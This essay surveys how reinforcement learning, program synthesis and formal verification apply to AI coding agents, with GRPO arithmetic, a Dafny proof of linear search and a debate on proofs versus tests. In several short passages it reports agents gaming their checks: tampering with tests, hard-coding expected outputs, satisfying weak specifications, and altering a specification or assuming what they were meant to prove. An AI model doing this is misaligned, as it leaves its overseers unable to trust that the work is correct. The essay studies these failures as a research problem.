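# Do reinforcement learning and formal methods transfer to AI coding agents?

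## Coding agents, reward training, program synthesis and formal verification

A coding agent is a large language model that reads, writes, runs and revises code over many steps, with tools such as a file editor and a command line. These agents now produce code faster than people can review it, and developers mostly rely on tests to train them and check their work. Three older fields may offer better methods. Reinforcement-learning theory studies how a learner improves from a score. Program synthesis searches for a program that meets a stated requirement, and formal verification proves that a given program meets its requirement. Researchers disagree about how much of this work applies to coding agents.

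### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the prompt has a maximum length, the harness sometimes has to replace older material with a summary.

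Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* splits the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more information from the user. The evidence that the work is finished is therefore often a test run that the agent started, sometimes on tests it also wrote.

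### Training on a score

A language model first learns by predicting text. Developers can then fine-tune it on example solutions, which teaches it to reproduce each example piece by piece. Reinforcement learning doesn't use example solutions. The model generates a whole attempt y at a task x, a checker gives the attempt a numerical reward r(x, y), and training adjusts the model to increase its average reward. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, points out that this suits code because two correct programs can differ in every line, and a reward on the finished program credits both.

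For chatbots, the reward usually came from a second model that developers had trained on human preferences. For code, it can come from a deterministic checker, usually a set of tests. The checker can also be a program verifier, and a reward computed from the verifier's report is called a verifier reward.

Tan describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a natural default for training of this kind. For each task the model makes a group of independent attempts, and the checker scores them all. Attempt i then receives an "advantage", which measures how it did against the rest of its group:

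A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model tries a bug fix eight times and gets a reward of 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If two attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly. GRPO also limits how far a single update can go. In Tan's own runs, the incentive to change the probability of a piece of text ran out once the text had become 28% more likely or 20% less likely than before.

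If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a serious problem for hard tasks, where attempts usually fail. One response is reward shaping, which gives partial credit for progress.

GRPO simplified an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial attempt, and computes the advantage from that prediction. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives two drawbacks of the value model. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, and its predictions are very hard to make because later steps in a long attempt may revise or contradict earlier ones. In a comparison on a mathematics benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual default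 settings but came close after the researchers tuned one parameter. So the case for GRPO is largely that it needs less computation and tuning.

Assigning credit is harder for agents, because an attempt may consist of dozens of separate actions. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply GRPO to whole sessions of up to 20 turns and give everything the model wrote in a session the same advantage. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that a correct decision about where the bug lies then gets the same credit as a later edit that breaks the patch. The KwaiKAT team, which builds the KAT-Coder models, also lists coarse credit among the problems of long agent tasks in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The team trains with a version of PPO that includes a value model.

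The same report describes how the team builds scored training tasks from code changes that real projects accepted, along with the tests that came with them. Each task includes a description of the problem, a working copy of the project from before the change, and a set of tests. Some of the tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing. A patch counts as correct if and only if it passes them all. Much of the work is getting old projects to run. The team raised the success rate of its automatic setup from 16.5% to 57.2% and ended up with more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. It also deletes each project's version history, since an agent could otherwise look up the real fix.

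Even so, the KwaiKAT team found that filtering attempts by test success alone was misleading. Some passing attempts hard-coded the expected behaviour or tampered with the tests, while some failing ones contained good search and diagnosis. Raising the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A common defence is to grade with tests hidden from the agent.

### Program synthesis

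Program synthesis starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, in a form that a machine can check. Write φ(x, y) for "y is an acceptable output for input x". The synthesis problem is to find a program P such that φ(x, P(x)) holds for every input x, or in symbols:

∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x))

A specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, might require that the output be at least a, be at least b, and equal one of them. It doesn't include a method for computing the answer, so the synthesizer has to find the comparison "if a ≥ b then a else b". If whoever writes the specification forgets the last requirement, |a| + |b| is also a valid solution.

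The logician Alonzo Church posed a version of the program synthesis problem for circuits in "Application of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis", a 1957 talk at Cornell that Friedman (1963) reviewed for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Later researchers tried deductive synthesis, which derives a program from its specification by logical rules. *Synthesis*, a paper from the research institute SRI, has rules that introduce conditional branches and recursive calls. Another SRI document, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, called the early systems unimpressive beside a human programmer and partly blamed weak theorem provers. Inductive synthesis instead generalizes from examples of correct behaviour, often through counterexample-guided search, in which a checker returns an input on which the current candidate program fails and the next candidate has to handle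 it.

A coding agent that works from an issue report and a test suite also searches for a program, but under looser conditions. The issue report describes the requirement in English instead of as a formula φ, and the tests check a finite list of inputs instead of every x.

### Formal verification, by way of a linear search

Formal verification proves that a given program meets its specification on every input. The standard teaching example is linear search, which goes through an array (a list of values numbered from 0) until it finds a target, then returns the target's position, or a negative number if the target is absent. The version below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. It adapts the example in the official Dafny guide, the web version of Koenig and Leino's tutorial *Getting Started with Dafny*.

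```
method Find(xs: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  // specification
  ensures pos >= 0 ==> pos < xs.Length && xs[pos] == target
  ensures pos < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < xs.Length ==> xs[j] != target
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < xs.Length
    // proof annotations
    invariant 0 <= pos <= xs.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> xs[j] != target
  {
    if xs[pos] == target { return; }
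    pos := pos + 1;
  }
  pos := -1;
}
```

The lines that begin with `ensures` are postconditions, statements that must be true whenever the method returns. The arrow `==>` means "implies". If the result is zero or more, it must be a position in the array that holds the target. If the result is negative, the target must not be in the array.

A specification can also contain preconditions, which Dafny marks with `requires`. The caller must prove that they hold before the method runs. Linear search needs none, but binary search, which finds a value quickly by repeatedly halving the search range, requires a sorted array. Dafny rejects any call to it unless it can prove that the array is sorted.

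The loop is hard to verify because it may run any number of times, and the verifier cannot follow every possible run. The programmer has to supply loop invariants, which are statements that are true when execution first reaches the loop and after every pass. The two invariants here are that `pos` stays between 0 and the length of the array, and that no element before `pos` equals the target. The verifier needs these proof annotations to complete the proof, but they do not change what the program does when it runs.

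Dafny must now establish three things about the invariants. The reasoning is short enough to do by hand.

1. They hold on entry. At the start `pos` is 0, which lies between 0 and the length. There are no elements before position 0, so the claim that none of them equals the target is true because there is nothing to contradict it. Logicians call this vacuous truth.
2. Each pass preserves them. Assume that both invariants hold and that `pos` is below the length. If the element at `pos` equals the target, the method returns, and the result is a valid position that holds the target, just as the postconditions require. Otherwise `pos` goes up by one. The element it has just passed is not the target, so there is still no match before `pos`, and `pos` cannot have gone beyond the length because it was strictly below it.
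3. They imply the result at the end. The loop stops when `pos` is no longer below the length. The invariant caps `pos` at the length, so the two are equal. "No match before `pos`" now covers the whole array, and that is exactly what the postcondition demands before the method may return −1.

This is a proof by induction on the number of passes through the loop, and it holds for arrays of any length. Dafny also proves that the program never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. To prove that the loop ends, Dafny needs a quantity that decreases with every pass and cannot fall below zero. Here it finds one automatically, the length minus `pos`.

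Each of these statements is a proof obligation. Ma and colleagues sort them into postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. Dafny generates the obligations from the annotated program and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that proves or refutes logical formulas about things like numbers and arrays.

Loop invariants have to be exact. *Loop Invariants*, from the documentation for the Go verifier Gobra, shows this with the same search. If the lower bound on the position is 1 instead of 0, Gobra reports that the invariant might not be established, since the search starts at 0. If the programmer requires the position to stay strictly below the length, Gobra reports that the invariant might not be preserved, because the two are equal after the last pass. If the programmer leaves out the invariant about the elements already searched, Gobra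 reports that a postcondition might not hold, even though the code is correct.

A verifier can reject a program because the program is wrong or because a hint is missing, and according to the Dafny guide, it can be hard to tell which.

### What a test would check

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. For `Find`, a programmer might use the array [4, 8, 15], check that searching for 8 gives 1, and check that searching for 5 gives a negative number. Both tests still pass if the programmer makes the common mistake of writing the loop condition as `pos < xs.Length - 1`, so that the search never looks at the last element. A search for 15 would expose the bug, if someone thought to write that test. Dafny rejects the faulty version without that test, because when the loop ends the invariants don't cover the last element and so don't imply the postcondition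 for a negative result.

More tests help, but they cannot cover every input. With arrays of just ten 32-bit integers, there are 2^352 combinations of array and target, or about 10^106. Testing is still useful because bugs tend to cluster at boundaries such as the last element, and good testers check there.

Tests have some advantages over proofs. They don't require invariants, and a failing test gives the programmer a specific input on which something went wrong, whereas a failed proof may only mean that a hint is missing. Tests also run the actual program, with its real libraries and compiler.

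### Program verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus for Rust and Nagini for Python are program verifiers. The user writes code, a specification and some annotations, and a solver does the routine logic. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle require more input. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, which transform the statement until nothing is left to prove. A small program called the kernel then checks the complete proof. Tan's minimal example proves b = a from the assumption a = b with one command that invokes the symmetry of equality. In Dafny, nobody would write that step, because the solver would prove it.

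Tan sums up the trade-off as automation against expressive power. Verifiers make proofs faster to write but limit what the proofs can be about, while proof assistants are slower and allow a wider range of mathematics. The difference also affects how well language models do. Tan cites a benchmark on which off-the-shelf models solved 82% of tasks in Dafny and 44% in Verus, both verifiers, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. Newer models will have changed those numbers, but I expect the ordering to last longer.

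The tools also differ in what their users have to trust. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold for the running program. With Dafny, it includes the translation into obligations and the solver, both large and complicated. With Lean, checking the proof itself depends on a small kernel, and other groups have written independent kernels so that a disagreement between them would reveal a bug. In a 2026 talk, speakers from the organization that develops Lean called Dafny's trusted base "vast". They have a product to promote, but Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, also built Z3, the solver that Dafny uses. According to the talk, he moved on because small edits to the code broke the proofs when people used Z3 to verify whole programs.

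The boundary is becoming less sharp. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean, ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary results from the same talk.

### What a proof does not cover

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be too weak. The Dafny guide has an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so a method that always returns 0 satisfies it. Similarly, if someone deletes linear search's postcondition for negative results, the single line `pos := -1` verifies, because the specification no longer rules out reporting every target as missing. Tan notes that a verifier's acceptance implies that the program meets the specification it was given, but not that this specification matches the one people intended. Specification hacking occurs when a model earns its reward by meeting a weak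 specification without serving the specification's purpose.

Reasonable specifications leave things out too. The one for `Find` does not specify which position to return when the target occurs twice; Ma and colleagues use a stricter version that requires the search to return the first. Neither version limits running time or memory. The Lean talk describes an AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved, for data within a stated size limit, that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. That guarantee is valuable, but a "compressor" that left every file at its full size would also have this round-trip property.

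A program can also contain statements that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Dafny's `assume` does this, and `assume false` makes anything after it provable. Anyone who relies on a verified program has to check that no such statement remains.

There is also a gap between the verified source code and the software that runs. Dafny compiles to ordinary languages such as C#, Java and Go, so users have to trust the compiler as well as the operating system and hardware. SampCert, a set of privacy routines with Lean proofs that Amazon uses in production, extracts its code with a custom tool instead of the Lean compiler, so its users have to trust that tool.

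In large existing projects, the gap between the verified program and the code in use can be even wider. Ma and colleagues give their agent issues from popular Python projects. For each issue, the agent writes a patch for the project and a separate Python program that models the required behaviour, which it proves correct with Nagini. The verifier checks only the model program. The project's tests check the patch, and Ma and colleagues use the test result as their main measure.

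## Three views of whether the ideas transfer

People who build and study software disagree about how long tests will keep the leading role that Ma and colleagues give them. Some expect proof to become the normal check on AI-written code, replacing much testing and human review. Others think proof will remain limited to the small part of software that has a good specification. A third group relies on tests that run the program, and expects general improvements in the models to matter more than any special method. Few people hold one of these views without mixing in parts of the others.

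### Proof as the standard check

For decades, formal verification was used mostly in research projects. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring it into mainstream software engineering.

1. Developers have avoided proofs because of the cost. For most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. In seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, each line of code needed about 23 lines of proof.
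2. Language models are getting good at writing proofs. An expert still has to guide them, but Kleppmann expects the process to become fully automatic within a few years, which would make proofs far cheaper.
3. AI-written code also raises the demand for proofs, because people would otherwise have to review it. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct.
4. Proof writing tolerates a model's mistakes unusually well. If the model invents a step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is small, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past it.
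5. What remains is to state the right specification, and Kleppmann calls this "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand".

He concludes that programmers could stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. He suspects that the last obstacle will be cultural, because people will be slow to realize the methods have become practical.

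The point about invented proofs is the strongest of these. The comparison with compilers is weaker, because a source program determines what the machine code must compute for every input, while a specification usually leaves much open. The specification for `Find` doesn't limit running time, so a programmer who cares about speed still has to measure the program or read it. Kleppmann's remark about specifications also uses an odd baseline, since hardly anyone writes proofs by hand now. A team that writes none needs to know whether a specification takes less work than the tests and reviews it would replace.

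Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), puts more weight on the limits of code review in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* His example is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of people and survived two years of review. Agents now produce code far faster than the programmer who wrote that bug, but the defences are the same.

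De Moura argues that tests don't solve the problem, because a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It compiles large databases such as PostgreSQL, but de Moura says it also hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He grants that property-based testing would probably catch this case. (The programmer states a general property, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that violates it.) Still, he thinks tests can only give confidence, while "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input.

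That is true of the statement the proof establishes but not of the whole process, since an agent can satisfy a weak specification or slip in an unproved assumption.

De Moura's main evidence that proofs have become practical is the conversion of zlib to Lean, with a proof that decompression undoes compression. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization behind Lean, ran the experiment with Claude, a general-purpose model, without building special tools. The agent's readable Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests. The agent chose the theorem's size limit of about one gigabyte, which doesn't come from zlib, so that it could finish the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. When he wrote, a faster version and a proof that it matches the readable one were still in progress.

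De Moura infers that "the barrier to verified software is no longer AI capability" and that the proof tools are now the bottleneck. One library is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially because zlib is a relatively easy case. He acknowledges that it is a sequential program with a clean published standard, and that a database or a distributed system would be harder to verify.

For programs without such a standard, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. For instance, a team could write the simplest possible sorting routine and have the agent prove that an optimized version always returns the same result. He also expects proofs to help components work together. Two components can pass all their own tests and still fail when combined, but if both are proved correct against a shared specification, they will fit together, at least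 in the respects that the specification covers.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls this way of working "vericoding". A person writes the specification, the AI writes both the code and the proof, and a small program checks the proof. Tegmark thinks checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and he puts the checker at 300 lines of Python. On an easier task, proving that existing code meets its specification, he reports that success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. For full vericoding he gives the success rates that Tan also cites, which are highest for Dafny and lowest for Lean.

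These rates fit poorly with the point about the small checker. Lean has the small kernel, so its proofs were the easiest for people to check in 2025, but models found proofs most easily in a different tool. The rates also exclude the work of writing specifications, because the models started from finished ones.

Beyond software engineering, Tegmark wants people to stop deploying the most powerful neural networks directly and instead use them to write verified programs that contain what the networks have learned. He points out that a scientist who invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket doesn't go along to steer it. He conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. He supports this by comparing cats, which can't code at all, with people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know.

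The British public research agency ARIA is funding work on a related idea. Ammann (2026), who heads the programme, observes in *Safeguarded AI* that agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to check it has not kept pace. The programme funds tools that would let fleets of agents produce verified software and designs, beginning with cybersecurity. There is a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

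Ammann writes that as proof search scales, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit. One strand of the programme therefore works on interfaces that help people write specifications and notice edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another examines whose preferences a specification should reflect when it sets, for example, an acceptable level of risk. Ammann also lists doubts about the plan. How much agents can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and the programme keeps under review whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

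The trading firm Jane Street is building a team for formal methods, after its technologist Yaron Minsky told people for 25 years that the firm was not interested in them. *Formal methods and the future of programming* (Minsky, 2026) attributes the change partly to AI models reducing the work involved. In the firm's experience, models can't complete a complex proof alone, but they do much of the tedious work and supply the technical details of each proof system. A programmer who understands why a program works, but could never have proved it in a proof assistant, can now make progress.

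The benefits of formal methods have also grown. According to Jane Street, agents are good at reaching an immediate goal but much worse at keeping a codebase in order. Their code tends to be overcomplicated and to break rules that the rest of the code depends on, so people spend a lot of time checking it. Formal methods could save some of that time. They could also help the agents directly, because a failed proof is a form of feedback, and "agents thrive on feedback" both in reinforcement learning and in everyday use.

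Jane Street bases this view on long experience with type systems, which it regards as a lightweight formal method. A type system that prevents data races, in which parts of a program interfere with each other's use of memory, removes every such bug except in code that deliberately bypasses it. The firm has seen agents benefit from guarantees of this kind. That experience supports its hope, not yet confirmed, that agents will also benefit from full proofs.

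Unlike Kleppmann, Jane Street doesn't want to stop reading code. In his 2026 talk *Now more than ever*, Minsky treated code review as crucial for both quality and human understanding, even though agents change how it works. Proofs would make review more efficient but wouldn't replace it.

### Proof where a good specification exists

Galois, a company that applies formal methods for clients, has often encountered the problem of specifications. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds (2025) of Galois distinguishes difficult work from work that is merely expensive.

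1. Once a good specification exists, verifying a system is only expensive. Researchers have already verified a C compiler, so with a large enough budget they could verify GCC, the widely used one.
2. Useful specifications tend to share some features. They are mathematically simple and easy to reason about, they describe a system with a clear boundary, its designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels meet these conditions naturally, and they are also the famous successes of formal verification.
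3. Most systems don't meet them. Nobody can state precisely what a web browser is, so money alone would not produce a verified one.
4. If AI makes proofs cheap, people will "quickly verify every compiler and microkernel" and then get stuck. "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

According to Dodds, a system typically has too many specifications, all of them partial, and they contradict each other. A client might have a two-slide presentation, or 7,000 pages of requirements in loosely structured prose. When his team found a conflict between a system and its documents, clients would reply that it didn't matter or that they had changed that part six months ago. When he tried to write a formal specification with them, they often had no opinion about the unusual cases he raised, because their work had never required one.

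Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF in another DARPA project, working with the association that develops the standard. The specification it ended up with matched neither what real PDF readers do nor any agreed idea of what they should do, even though the format's well-maintained standard and many implementations should have made it an easy case. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some files clearly conform to the standard and some are clearly malicious, but the team could not classify the majority.

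This is good evidence for a narrower claim than the essay's title. Parsers are on Dodds's own list of programs that suit formalization, and reading a PDF is largely parsing. The difficulty arose because no one in the format's history had the power to decide what counts as a PDF. A system without a complete specification can still have important properties that people can state exactly. Dodds himself mentions Rust's borrow checker, which guarantees that a program in the safe part of the language won't cause memory errors, whatever the program is for. Nobody can specify a browser, but "no web page can make it read memory outside its own" is a clear requirement for any browser. Jane Street's enthusiasm is based on guarantees of this sort.

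Rewrites are another exception. Dodds treats the existing system as an informal specification, because any change in old software's behaviour may be a mistake. If an agent translates a program into another language or speeds it up, the old version, including its faults, defines correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a specification. This is de Moura's shortcut, and it could cover a fair amount of the work that companies give to agents.

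Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python with around a million users. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he distinguishes four levels: the properties that should always or never hold, the specification that describes what the system does, the implementation, and reality. Each gap between levels is hard to close, and a proof of correctness addresses only the one between specification and implementation.

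Hatfield-Dodds's clearest example is a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Such a proof would need a mathematical account of what is safe, and biologists don't yet understand much of the genetic material in the human body. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a formal model in cases like this only replaces one problem with another, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world.

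He is "broadly a fan" of AI-written verified software and objects only when people offer it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He doesn't expect explicit programs to beat machine learning at what it does best. He made this argument a year before Tegmark's talk, but it applies to replacing neural networks with the verified programs they write. Verified code could still be the right way to build a database.

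*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the Haskell programming blog Haskell for all, disputes the assumption that specifications are simpler than code. It is aimed at people who generate code from written specifications. The title is too strong as a general rule, since the specification of `Find` leaves out the loop and the rest of the method. But much business software consists of special cases, such as tax rules or discounts for certain customers. A precise specification of such software has to list the same cases as the program, so it saves little.

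In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), Arnaud Spiwack, who has a doctorate in formal proofs, tried the workflow that Kleppmann looks forward to. He wrote the specifications and a few type definitions, and an agent wrote nearly all the code and every proof in the proof assistant Rocq. The program was a small SAT solver, which works out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. He picked it partly because its specification is fairly clear.

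The agent's proof writing impressed him. When a proof needed an auxiliary fact that belonged in another file, the agent often added it there, which conventional proof automation doesn't do. When the code changed, the agent repaired the proofs, a job people find slow and painful. When it concluded that a statement was false, it produced counterexamples that helped him find his mistake.

Even so, he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand without proofs. The solver had a simple specification, but its main invariant ran to about 50 lines. He left out parts of the invariant, so the agent spent a long time on proofs that could not succeed. The parser and the command-line interface had no real specification. He also had to read the generated code carefully, because the specifications didn't cover how the algorithm worked and the agent would spoil the algorithm if that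 made a proof easier. By his rough estimate, the proofs cost a hundred times as much to generate as the program.

Spiwack stresses that this was a single small experiment. Still, an expert working on a well-specified problem is close to the best case for this method, so the result is evidence against making it the default for ordinary teams. It is weaker evidence against other uses of proof. He finds strong evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce, and he recommends using agents to maintain programs that already have proofs.

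### Tests and better models

Coding agents have improved a great deal with very little help from proofs. In the best-known explanation, *Verifiability* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Karpathy argues that neural networks automate what people can verify, whereas conventional software automates what people can specify. A model can practise a task if it can start afresh each time, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Models improve rapidly at such tasks, perhaps past the level of the best experts. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skill carries over from tasks the model can practise.

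Code had these features before anyone thought of training on proofs, because tests pass or fail and programs run or crash. In a later post that Willison quotes, Karpathy says the best coding model OpenAI sold could restructure an entire codebase while the company's free voice mode handled simple questions poorly. He gives verifiable rewards of this kind as one of two reasons for the difference.

A program verifier has these features as well, so Karpathy's argument doesn't by itself favour tests over proofs. A refinement he made in 2026 helps to explain why tests have the lead. In his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which he had a model write from his talk, he argues that a model's strength at a task depends on how verifiable the task is, how much attention the laboratories gave it in training, how much data covers it and how much money it is worth. He suspects, for example, that GPT-4 improved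 at chess partly because its training data contained more chess.

Training data is much easier to get for tests than for formal verification, because ordinary projects already have tests. That is why the KwaiKAT team could build its training tasks from old code changes. Few of those projects have a formal specification, and someone would have to write one before a verifier could score anything. This gap could shrink if laboratories paid for specifications in bulk. Karpathy advises founders to look for valuable tasks that are verifiable but undertrained, and verified software may be one of them.

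Karpathy also describes general progress from a user's point of view. Around December 2025 he noticed that larger pieces of code came out right, and before long he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. This is one programmer's impression, and he doesn't conclude that people can stop checking. As a warning, he describes a bug in his app MenuGen. An agent matched payments to user accounts by email address, although a customer may pay with one address and log in with another. Tests based on the same assumption would have passed, and a proof would have succeeded if its specification included that assumption. De Moura argues that proving forces every assumption into the open. Here, the proof might have required a statement that the two addresses are always the same, and a reader might have noticed that this is false.

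Testing can sometimes replace review. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes working at a chip company whose engineers didn't review code by default, because they trusted their tests enough that review added little reliability. They asked for a review only when they thought something was particularly tricky, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu thinks some of these practices suit work with AI, where one person can easily generate a lot of code. He compares testing with review, so his account isn't an argument against proofs. He also stresses that someone who has spent 20 years on testing will be much better at it than an equally talented engineer who gives it 5% of their time, so a team whose agent writes a few tests at the end of a task can't expect the chip company's results.

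Property-based testing is the main way to get more from tests, and it brings them closer to formal methods. The two postconditions of `Find` can be used unchanged as a test. A tool generates thousands of arrays and targets, runs the method on each pair and checks whether both postconditions hold. It will probably eventually try an array whose only match is the last element, which would expose the bug that the two hand-written tests missed. Nobody has to write loop invariants, and the check runs on the real program. However, the tool tries only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

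This technique has a good record. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026), which pair it with coding agents as "autonomous specification-driven development", list more than 200 faults that the technique exposed in basic software for cars. More than 100 of them were inconsistencies in the industry's own standard, so tests of this kind can find errors in a specification as well as in code. Amazon's engineers used a similar tool to check that a new component of their storage service S3 behaves like a simpler reference version. Specialists chose the properties in these examples, which therefore don't show whether agents would choose equally revealing ones. One speaker at the University of Maryland nevertheless forecasts that AI will lead developers to lean on specifications like property-based tests more than ever before.

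Some of the best support for relying on general-purpose models comes from people who favour proof. Claude produced the zlib proof with no special training in theorem proving. ARIA had earmarked £18 million for fine-tuning models, but Ammann reports that it moved the money into tools after frontier AI improved faster than expected.

One difficulty with strong automatic scores is that someone has to build them. According to an O'Reilly commentary on Karpathy's essay, verification might be harder than training the models.

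### Where the views meet and where they part

The people who want proof to become standard also want tests. De Moura calls the two complementary, and Jane Street wants more property-based testing alongside its new work on proofs. Both methods succeeded on Cedar, the software that decides who may do what in some Amazon services. De Moura cites it as a system that Amazon verified in Lean, and the Topos Institute cites it because engineers used property-based testing to compare the implementation with a formal model. In a keynote at PLDI, a conference on programming languages, Kim (2026) proposed running both checks on every property that an AI suggests. A property that survives testing is a conjecture worth proving, and a proven property still has to hold when the real system runs. Dodds similarly calls a test case a limited, partial specification that is immediately useful.

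The disagreements that remain are largely about facts, and six of them matter for coding agents:

1. **Learning signal.** Karpathy's argument applies to any automatic score, so it leaves open whether models learn more from a verifier than from tests. De Moura thinks the detail of the feedback matters. He complains that solvers which return only pass or fail leave an AI with nothing to learn from, though verifiers such as Dafny and Gobra do at least report which obligation failed.
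2. **Search.** Kleppmann's agent guesses, fails and tries again until the checker accepts. Spiwack found this slow and expensive, and he thinks agents do best when they can call on specialized proof automation. The methods of program synthesis may reduce the number of guesses.
3. **Cheating.** De Moura holds that nobody can game a proof. Spiwack's agent altered his specification and assumed statements that it was supposed to prove.
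4. **Specifications.** Kleppmann and de Moura expect people to write them with help from AI. Dodds thinks that for most systems no complete and coherent one exists to be written. Partial properties and old versions of a program may lie between these positions.
5. **Scale.** The zlib proof concerns one library with a published standard. Proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, as Ammann notes, and real projects keep changing after the proof is done.
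6. **Value for effort.** Jane Street is betting that cheaper proofs will now repay their cost in ordinary software. Spiwack, on his one project, would have been faster without them.

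## What reinforcement-learning theory predicts and what training on tests has shown

Many of the factors that determine whether a model learns more from a verifier or from tests apply to any automatic score. Reinforcement-learning theory has results on rarely earned rewards, partial credit, and scores that only approximate the real goal. Its theorems concern small, fully described environments and usually assume a learner that starts with no skill, whereas a coding agent already knows how to program. Since 2025, several groups have trained agents on test results, which gives some evidence of how well the theory applies to coding agents.

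### When every attempt fails

GRPO moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

Σ_i A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x)

Here π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt y_i for task x, and ∇_θ gives the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. If every attempt in the group fails, or every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage A_i is 0 and the sum is 0.

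Suppose the model solves a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^G

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, a group of G = 8 attempts has a 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%, chance of containing at least one success. The other 85% of groups use about as much computation but leave the model unchanged. Doubling the group to 16 raises the chance to 28%, and reaching 90% takes 114 attempts. An all-or-nothing reward therefore works for tasks the model already solves occasionally, but poorly for those it has most to learn from.

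In practice, the waste is worse than an average success rate suggests. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. Before training, 26% of the model's attempts succeeded. If all the issues had been equally hard, 91% of them would have had at least one success in eight attempts. Only 51% did, because the model solved some issues reliably and others almost never. When the team then trained the model with an all-or-nothing test reward, on average only 47.9% of the groups carried any signal.

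### Learning from pass or fail alone

Even so, a pass-or-fail reward can teach an agent a good deal. Researchers first tried it on short, self-contained problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, count DeepMind's AlphaCode among the early work. That 2022 system for programming contests combined reinforcement learning with generating and filtering many programs. Later systems ran each program on unit tests and used the results as the reward.

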